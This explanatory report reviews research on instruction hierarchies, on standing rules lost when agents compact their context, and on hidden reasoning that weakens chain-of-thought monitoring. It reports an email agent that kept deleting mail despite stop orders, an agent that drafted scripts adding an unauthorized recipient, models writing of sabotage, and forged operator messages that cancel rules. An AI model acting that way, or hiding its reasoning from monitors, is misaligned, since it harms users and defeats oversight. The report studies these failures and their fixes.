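Many developers leave the architecture alone and train the model to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI teaches its models the order given earlier, from system down to tool. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible answers and *C<sub>i</sub>* the answers that satisfy the *i*-th source. Going down the order, the model should narrow the set of acceptable answers wherever it can:

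*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>* if that leaves at least one answer, and *B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing the PIN 1234. If a user asks for the PIN, no answer can satisfy both the rule and the request, so the model should ignore the request. A request for short answers doesn't conflict with the rule, so the model should follow both.

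Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind while another model kept searching for messages that would make it break the order. Short programs graded the answers. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but a judge preferred its ordinary chat answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

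These gains are large, with modest drawbacks, and they required no new architecture. But people could still get the model to break the order in about one in eight attempts. The training data may also have gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals, which current models handle poorly.

Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions, over matters such as formatting and word choice. Some models favored the system, some favored the user, and for others the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system more weight. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and its internal state predicted which side it would follow. Changing that state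 raised its compliance with the system from 13% to 53% in a test of only four conflicts.

The results for gpt-oss-20b are evidence against relying on priority training alone. OpenAI had trained this model to rank instructions, but attacks still succeeded up to 97% of the time until Shilov and colleagues added their gates. Closed models with more training may do better. In the same study, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded at most 36% of the time. That is still more than three times the rate for gpt-oss-20b with gates.

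Limits on tools are a stronger part of the reply, because they work even when the model mistakes a web page's text for the user's. An agent without permission to upload files can't leak them that way. Zverev and colleagues mention two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES, which control the flow of instructions and data from outside the model, and see them as compatible with changes inside it. Limits on tools are needed anyway, because no embedding or gate can determine what a user has authorized. An agent asked to install a program, for example, often has to follow instructions from a web page. But these limits can't block every attack, since an email assistant must be able to send email, and a hidden command can still distort a summary.

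Developers therefore have good reason to combine all three measures. They can add the separation after pre-training, as researchers did with the role vectors, the rotation and the gates. Wu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that role vectors might also be useful during pre-training, but no one seems to have published a test on a large model of whether building in the separation from the start works better than adding it later.

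## Limited context and the loss of standing rules

Marking who gave an instruction helps only while the instruction is still in the model's context. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, and it carried on (post and screenshot reproduced in Willison, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

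Yue blames compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a session with a summary. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is Yue's own account of the cause, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents it as hers. She wasn't completely sure of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also hardly explains why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, since they came after the deletions had begun. (The software may have held new messages back until the agent finished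 its turn, but that is a guess.)

Reports of the damage vary too. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, the incident database records that it "attempted to delete" emails, and a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said it had deleted the entire inbox.

### What happens during compaction

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the procedure in Pi, a coding agent:

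1. After each turn, the harness checks whether the conversation has nearly filled the context window.
2. It sets aside the most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens by default, and keeps them word for word. This usually covers 5 to 20 turns.
3. It sends everything older to a language model in a separate request. This can be a different model from the one doing the work. The request asks for a structured summary, with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions.
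4. It puts the summary in place of the older messages. The system prompt and the descriptions of the tools stay as they were.

Suppose a session contains 10,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions, 160,000 tokens of older messages and 20,000 tokens of recent ones. If a 1,600-token summary replaces the older messages, the next request has 31,600 tokens instead of 190,000. The summary is a hundredth the length of the messages it replaces, so if everything shrank evenly, a 20-token rule from the start of the session would get a fifth of a token. The rule survives only if the summarizing model gives it far more than its share of the space.

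A model often has little reason to keep a standing rule when it summarizes its context. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next. Such a briefing covers the work still to be done, and an instruction to wait for approval isn't part of that work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suspect that models select what they need to continue the task, which may not include the rules they need to continue it correctly.

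Some harnesses don't keep the recent messages. OpenCode, which Salle and colleagues used, replaces the whole history, including the user's first message, with a summary.

### Re-creating the inbox incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce what Yue described. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent an inbox, tools for reading and deleting email, and nearly the same instruction as Yue's. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with Pi's prompt, which they chose to match the incident. They then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletion.

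| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the next user message | 13 of 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted email without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

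Repeating the rule cut the deletions by more than half but didn't end them, likely because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary changed "suggest what to delete" to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads this summary and then a reminder to wait has conflicting instructions.

### Seven models and nine rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across more models and rules. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a long stretch of harmless work before it receives a request it can't fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so no one has to judge whether a violation occurred.

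Five of the nine rules are arbitrary company policies, for example a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four are general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. The three most important conditions gave these violation rates:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compaction |
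|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Without any rule (first column), the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the rule prevented all of these violations while it was visible but only about a third of them after compaction. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal while leaving out the rule. But each model's figures are based on 27 episodes, and DeepSeek's difference, 16 violations after compaction against 10 with no rule, could be chance.

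Violations of company policies rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of safety norms rose by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse things like disclosing a customer's social security number, so they still refuse when the rule is gone. They don't learn in training that a particular company prohibits purchases above $100.

To find out whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had a language model check which compacted contexts still contained it. The agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These episodes include two conditions with extra text designed to push the rule out of the summary. For 81 episodes with ordinary compaction, a majority vote of three judges gave similar rates, 0% and 40%. The best evidence is an experiment on GLM-5.1, in which the agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted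 it and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Where the rule stood in the conversation made a large difference. With three models and the five company policies, compaction raised violations by these amounts:

| Where the rule stood | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
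| Result of a tool | 33 points |

The harness never summarizes the system message, which it recognizes by the role markers described earlier, so a rule placed there can't disappear. A company that deploys an agent can put rules in that message, but a user who types a rule into the chat usually can't.

### Is the summarizer or the agent at fault?

GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment. It might be better at obeying rules, or it might just write better summaries. Chen separated the two by letting one model write the summary and another act on it, again with the five company policies:

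| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

With GLM's summaries, all three agents rarely broke the rules. With DeepSeek's summaries, GLM broke them about half the time, so GLM's good result came mostly from its summaries. The agent also matters. Acting on the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude, so Chen goes slightly too far in concluding that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent. Average violation rates ranged from 9% to 60% across summarizers and from 29% to 55% across agents. These numbers are rough because each cell of the table has only 15 episodes.

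A safety test of the agent alone can therefore miss the fault. If a developer later switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, the agent may start breaking rules it used to follow, even though its own weights haven't changed.

The 30% shouldn't be read as a rate for real products, because Chen's sessions are synthetic and short, and the summaries had a tight word limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% is therefore close to the rate under the harshest setting. But the effect was even larger with some widely used software. DeepSeek violated the rule in 95% of 20 episodes, and GLM in 70%, when the summaries came from the official summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents.

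### How often rules disappear in longer work

Salle and colleagues used tasks that are closer to real work and run for hours. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original but not read its code. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. Another model checked each summary for the three rules. A researcher labelled 110 of the summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the model.

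On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary. By the tenth compaction 1.93 were missing, and by the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule has no way back unless someone repeats it. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Compactions per run, triggered at 160,000 tokens | Compactions per run, triggered at 380,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
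|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0% |

(The compaction counts cover all three benchmarks, and the missing rules only ProgramBench.)

Part of the rise between the first and the thirtieth compaction probably comes from a change in the mix of models. Opus kept the rules best and rarely reached a tenth compaction, so the later averages come mostly from runs by the two OpenAI models. This doesn't affect the loss measured at the first compaction.

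Task scores barely changed. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers. Its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

Some agents broke the ProgramBench rules, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking the rules might instead cause them to be lost, since an agent that is already copying the original has little incentive to restate the ban in its summary. Their experiment is strong evidence that rules disappear in long tasks, but it doesn't show that agents then behave worse. The evidence for that comes from Chen's tests and the inbox experiment.

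They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, from which they extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the conversation. The next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted only 6.2% of the requirements for the product, such as a new button, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch. An agent can often reconstruct what it was building from the files it has written, but an instruction like "Don't change the login page" leaves no trace in those files, because following it changes nothing.

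Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses with their test suite, ConPact, which Salle and colleagues cite as COMPINT. They inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. Methods that only cut text without asking a language model for a summary kept almost none. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Again, rules about how to work were kept least often.

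The gap between 81% and 17% has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and they placed each rule once, at the start of an often unrelated history. The programmers' instructions mostly concerned the work at hand, and more than a third were product requirements, which summaries tend to keep. Artificial placement doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that software developers had written into real bug reports and feature requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. A loss of about a third of working instructions at each compaction is the more realistic estimate for a current coding agent, but it is based on only 44 sessions.

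### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the fault

A benchmark usually has one fixed goal and scores only the result. An agent that has lost a ban on using the internet can still write a program that passes every test, and may do so more easily. On the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent's work is saved on disk, so it can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its files. These benchmarks also don't add rules partway through a task, as users do in practice.

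Safety tests can also understate the damage from compaction because they mostly check things that models refuse to do anyway, such as revealing private data. Chen found that compaction did little damage to these refusals. A test made only of such requests would have measured an increase of 6 points, compared with 50 for the company policies.

The testing software can also hide the loss. In UK AISI's Inspect, compaction by summary leaves the system messages and the original input messages in place, so a rule written in either survives every compaction. This design is sensible for a fair test of ability, but the same agent may later run in a harness that summarizes the user's first message, and the test wouldn't have measured the effect of that.

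A laboratory could test for this fault by giving the agent an arbitrary rule in a user message, letting the harness compact the session several times, and then making a request that conflicts with the rule. The test should use the harness and summarizing model that customers will use. Chen's results suggest repeating the compaction, since violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Putting the rule back

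The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Chen's version, called Constraint Pinning, stores them separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. The rules took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The agents completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule had stayed in the full conversation, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

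Asking the summarizing model to be more careful works less well. Salle and colleagues already asked for persistent constraints in their prompt, and the models dropped them anyway. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically for such rules, but fewer than 40% of them survived in long chats.

The software has to recognize a rule before it can keep it. Chen's test supplied each rule in a form that was easy to quote, but in a real conversation a rule may be half a sentence in the middle of a request, as Yue's was. Wang and colleagues had a small model with 9 billion parameters read every user message and list any rules it found. The harness then attached the list, which contained 90 to 95% of the rules, to the summary. Models given two possible answers, one of which broke the rule, chose the permitted one 93 to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone and 50% expected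 from guessing. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

Users also change their minds. If Yue had eventually told the agent to go ahead, a pinned rule to wait would have been out of date. In the basic design of Wang and colleagues, the model only adds to the list, so a product would also need a way to remove rules. But if messages can cancel a rule, false ones may cancel it too. When Chen added a message that pretended to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced this only to 10%. Chen proposes giving the operator a channel outside the stream of tokens.

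Some products already restore part of the context after a compaction. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code automatically reloads most of the material it loads at startup, which can include a file of project rules. OpenClaw similarly re-inserts two sections of its rules file by default, one of them titled "Red Lines", according to *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, a change to its code. A rule typed during the session isn't in either file unless someone adds it.

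For actions that are hard to reverse, it is safer not to rely on the agent's context at all. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) recommends treating the turn after a compaction as a new session, in which the harness has to reload the task and its permissions before the agent can use any tool. Zava cites an internal OpenAI report about an agent that lost its context partway through a task, took up an unrelated and malicious email task, and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. Requiring a click from Yue before the delete tool ran would have been an even simpler safeguard, and it would have kept the emails safe whether the cause was compaction, a leftover instruction or something else.

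### Rules the model overlooks while they are still there

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. From the agent's behavior alone, this looks the same as losing the rule, but someone with access to the exact input can tell which happened by searching it for the rule. If the rule is missing, compaction or some other cut removed it; otherwise, the model failed to apply it.

Long inputs make this second fault more likely. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85% as inputs grow, even when all the relevant information is present. Most of this research concerns finding facts, but some concerns rules. Chen summarizes a 2026 study by Gamage, in which agents broke prohibitions more often as the conversation got longer but kept following instructions to do something. A 2025 study by Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents' refusals became unstable in long contexts.

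OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training one of them on this ability kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether the instructions were still in the context, so the models may have lost access to them or failed to use them while they were still there.

The compaction experiments mostly rule out neglect as an explanation for their findings. In Chen's test, GLM never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. That conversation is too short to show much about million-token windows, but the inbox agent also deleted nothing before compaction, even with up to 100,000 tokens in its context.

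Re-inserting a rule may help with both faults, because it also moves the rule closer to the current request. This would fit Chen's finding that agents handled permitted requests slightly better when the rule was pinned than when it was far back in the conversation. Re-insertion doesn't guarantee compliance, though. In 13 of 100 inbox sessions, the agent deleted email shortly after reading the repeated rule, even though its context was short by then.

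### Would a longer window solve it?

If a whole session fits in the context window, the harness doesn't need to compact it, so no rule can disappear this way. Raising the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut GPT-5.4's compactions from 15 per run to 2. Longer windows therefore help for sessions of a given length, but agents' tasks are also getting longer, so for many of them a larger window only postpones the first compaction.

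The first compaction may also do more damage when it comes later. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of the rules in one setting. With 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% in that setting, although the summaries were about as long as before. Compacting early and often isn't clearly better, because each compaction is another chance to lose the rule. If a rule survives each one with probability *s*, it survives *k* of them with probability *s<sup>k</sup>*. Ten compactions at 90% leave 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, almost the same as one compaction of the long history. (This assumes that every compaction is equally risky, which nobody has tested over a complete session.)

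Developers also often choose not to fill the window. A long context costs more to process, and Anthropic advises keeping the active context small because answers get worse as a conversation grows. Amazon's documentation page *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on its service, which is 15% of Claude Opus 4.6's window of 1 million tokens. A developer who raises the trigger will lose fewer rules to summaries but will depend more on the model to notice a single sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

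A window of any size also fills sooner in languages that need more tokens for the same text.

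## Reasoning in text or in hidden vectors

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which make up much of the text in its context window. People or monitoring software can read these steps because of how developers design the network before pre-training. With a different design, the model could pass intermediate results along as vectors, which may save computation but would leave less text to read.

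The vocabulary faults described earlier mostly came to light after the models were in use, but the safety debate about hidden reasoning began before leading models used it. In July 2025, when those models still reasoned in text, researchers from several leading laboratories publicly warned about losing readable reasoning. As of December 2026, leading models still largely reason in text. But in September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had built a limited form of hidden reasoning into GPT-6 Astra, so the technique is no longer confined to research models.

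### Two ways to pass on an intermediate result

In the usual design, the model uses the last layer's vector *h* to choose one token, and that token's embedding is the next input. When processing later tokens, the model can also use the internal vectors of earlier ones through attention, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first layer only as a written token.

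In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed Coconut, which skips the written token during reasoning and feeds *h* straight back in as the next input vector. The model returns to ordinary tokens when it writes the answer. A looped transformer, such as the one Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, makes a smaller change. It still writes tokens, but it runs a block of layers several times before producing each one, an approach also called recurrent depth.

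Suppose three models each store 36 layers and take 1,000 reasoning steps. The looped one runs 12 of its layers once and the other 24 four times:

| Design | Layers the model runs between one readable token and the next |
|---|---|
| Usual | 36 |
| Looped | 12 + 4 × 24 = 108 |
| Vector fed back | 1,000 × 36 = 36,000 |

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this idea into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through anything readable. They count simple operations instead of layers because it isn't obvious what should count as one layer. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding eight numbers takes three steps (four pairs, then two, then one).

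Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters has a calculated depth of at most 4,490 steps, and the version with 27 billion has at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the maximum depth. Making an ordinary model bigger therefore adds hidden depth fairly slowly, while changing the architecture can add a lot at once.

A limit on the number of loops caps the depth of computation for each token, but not always for a whole answer. In some looped designs, a token's early passes can read vectors that earlier tokens produced in their last passes. Information can then move from late passes to early ones without being written as a token, so the depth for a single token would underestimate the depth for the whole answer.

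### How much a token and a vector can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,700 tokens.

The second figure is only an upper limit. It counts two vectors as different messages even if they differ in the last bit of a single number, and the next layer would treat those two almost identically. The numbers in a vector also tend to vary together, so many of the possible combinations never occur. If a network could tell apart four levels in each of 500 independent directions, to pick some arbitrary values, the vector would carry 1,000 bits, or about 57 tokens' worth. (The limit for tokens is generous too. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 carries only 3 bits.)

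A vector can probably carry much more than a token, but we shouldn't expect it to carry 3,700 times as much useful reasoning. A model that reasons in text can also make up some of the difference by writing more tokens, though each one requires a full pass through the network.

### Measured gains

Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It did better on reasoning tasks when it repeated its block of layers more times, without writing any extra text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies or give the models' sizes.

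Looping doesn't save computation by itself, since running one block four times takes about as much as running four different blocks once each. Savings have to come from other changes, for example getting the same result with a smaller network or fewer written steps. Kahn mentions that hidden reasoning is also commercially attractive because competitors would find it harder to train their own models on reasoning they can't see.

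There seems to be no comparable published result from a leading model that feeds its vectors back directly. One obstacle is that training is harder to run in parallel. When the reasoning is text, the software can process all positions of a training example at once, but with vectors, each step needs the finished output of the one before. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in vectors) lists the information lost in text as a reason to expect a switch. But it also suggests that reasoning in natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning that a developer would have to do a lot of training before the alternative became better.

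### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that readable reasoning gives developers a rare chance to notice that a model intends to misbehave before it acts. Their argument rests mainly on the architecture. An ordinary transformer cannot complete a long series of steps in one pass, so on tasks that need one, the model has to use its written text as working memory. People can by default understand this text because the model learned from human writing. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, which helps monitoring but is less dependable.

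The most severe harms, such as sabotage that a model plans and conceals, probably require long reasoning. In published tests, models have written things like "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, or stated that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. A monitor that read the second statement could catch the prompt injection even though the model had mistaken the website's text for a valid instruction.

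Some measurements suggest that monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that could read a newer model's reasoning did substantially better than those limited to its actions.

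A model that reasons in vectors might not need to put any of its steps into words, even if its training never rewarded concealment. Korbak and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and, if they release the model, to document the decision in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). The advice is mild, and the researchers give it as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

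### How much is there to lose?

Written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what the model did. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside a Claude model. They gave it a hard math problem and a suggested answer to check. The written steps looked like a justification, but the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion. When they suggested no answer, the model described using a calculator when it had guessed.

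Korbak and colleagues accept that the written steps are incomplete but think a monitor can still be useful. That seems right for the hard tasks in their argument, where the model does part of its reasoning in the text. The argument is weaker for problems the model can guess at or solve in one pass, since the text may then contribute little to the answer.

Every model does some hidden reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to findings that reasoning models often reach the correct answer before they finish writing the steps. The choice is therefore how much hidden reasoning to allow. This weakens the case for treating any added depth as a disaster, but the amount still matters. A monitor can see most of a 1,000-step plan if the model can do only ten steps out of sight, but it may see none of the plan if the model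 can do all 1,000 that way.

Better tools for reading vectors might make up for part of the loss. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the network by the output matrix to show which tokens score highest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it could make Coconut's vectors readable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer technique from Anthropic that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique revealed reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output.

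These tools may work less well on a model that has learned to reason in vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking what training pushed a given part of the computation to do. Pre-training pushes written tokens to resemble human text, which is a good reason to expect people to understand them, but it puts no such pressure on vectors that the model passes only to itself. The tools may still recover some of the loss, but a developer would have to test them on the new architecture before relying on them.

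### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in the model would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which, according to Kahn, OpenAI used for only part of the network.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that GPT-4 couldn't do much in one pass, so a model with at most twice the depth still has to write down much of its reasoning. A developer could also double a network's depth by adding ordinary layers, which probably wouldn't have caused such alarm.

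Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained the model to use many loops and is limiting the number for now. If so, OpenAI could raise it with almost no effort under competitive pressure. Changing most architectural choices requires a new training run, but the number of loops may be closer to a setting, which OpenAI could also easily lower.

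Astra did prove harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning was shorter and often left out evidence that a monitor needs. It was also much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When UK AISI gave both models competition mathematics problems to solve in a single pass, Astra was right half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol on problems that take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

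It is disputed whether the looping contributed to this. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and had since joined OpenAI, said the company believed that the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what its written reasoning contains, which is one part of the problem. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the change too large to be explained by a jump in intelligence. Based on Astra's general abilities, he would have expected 5 to 9 minutes on UK AISI's test.

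OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text better, and after some changes of architecture. Both could have contributed in Astra's case, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. If that is right, keeping the usual architecture would only slow the loss of monitorability. It would still matter, because a deeper architecture would use up what remains sooner.

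### What the laboratories have said since

OpenAI has said the most, partly because it had to answer for Astra. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, calls monitoring the chain of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations. It adds that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at managing without it. Pachocki hopes to combine readable reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity.

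In the system card, OpenAI comes closer to a commitment, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't give the limit, and it says the monitoring could rely on internal activity instead of text, so this would not require OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning in words.

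The card also doesn't closely follow the 2025 advice on documentation. Its section on data and training never describes the architecture, and the later discussion of monitoring mentions architectural changes only to rule them out as a cause. The advice was about architectures without readable reasoning, though, and Astra still produces a good deal of readable reasoning. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more details later.

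Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still read a model's reasoning. Their recommendation doesn't bind the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might move further toward hidden reasoning even if OpenAI doesn't. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, including unreleased ones, so that outsiders could notice such a change before it reached a product.

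## How laboratories could review such choices before fixing them

A laboratory that reviewed a design choice before training could still change it. Redwood Research proposes that companies report their models' serial depth, but outsiders would then learn about the choice after the laboratory had made it.

### What laboratories explain today

The leading companies publish very little about why they chose a tokenizer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes filtered training data and reinforcement learning in its section on training but doesn't mention the tokenizer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the behavior of the company's web crawler in more detail, but its section on training also leaves out the tokenizer and the architecture. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture among the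 details Anthropic hadn't disclosed about Fable 5.

Developers of open models tend to explain more. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta supported its choice of a 128,000-entry vocabulary with a measurement: English tokens covered 3.94 characters on average, up from 3.17 in Llama 2. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 describes the model's tokenizer as more balanced for languages other than English. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models, took OLMo 2's vocabulary from the one OpenAI had built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These reasons concern compression, language coverage and convenience, not refusals or any other safety property.

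Safety reviews have been moving earlier in development, but the published ones don't cover choices as early as the tokenizer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for testing dangerous capabilities during development as well as before release. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until smaller-scale training had given more evidence of alignment.

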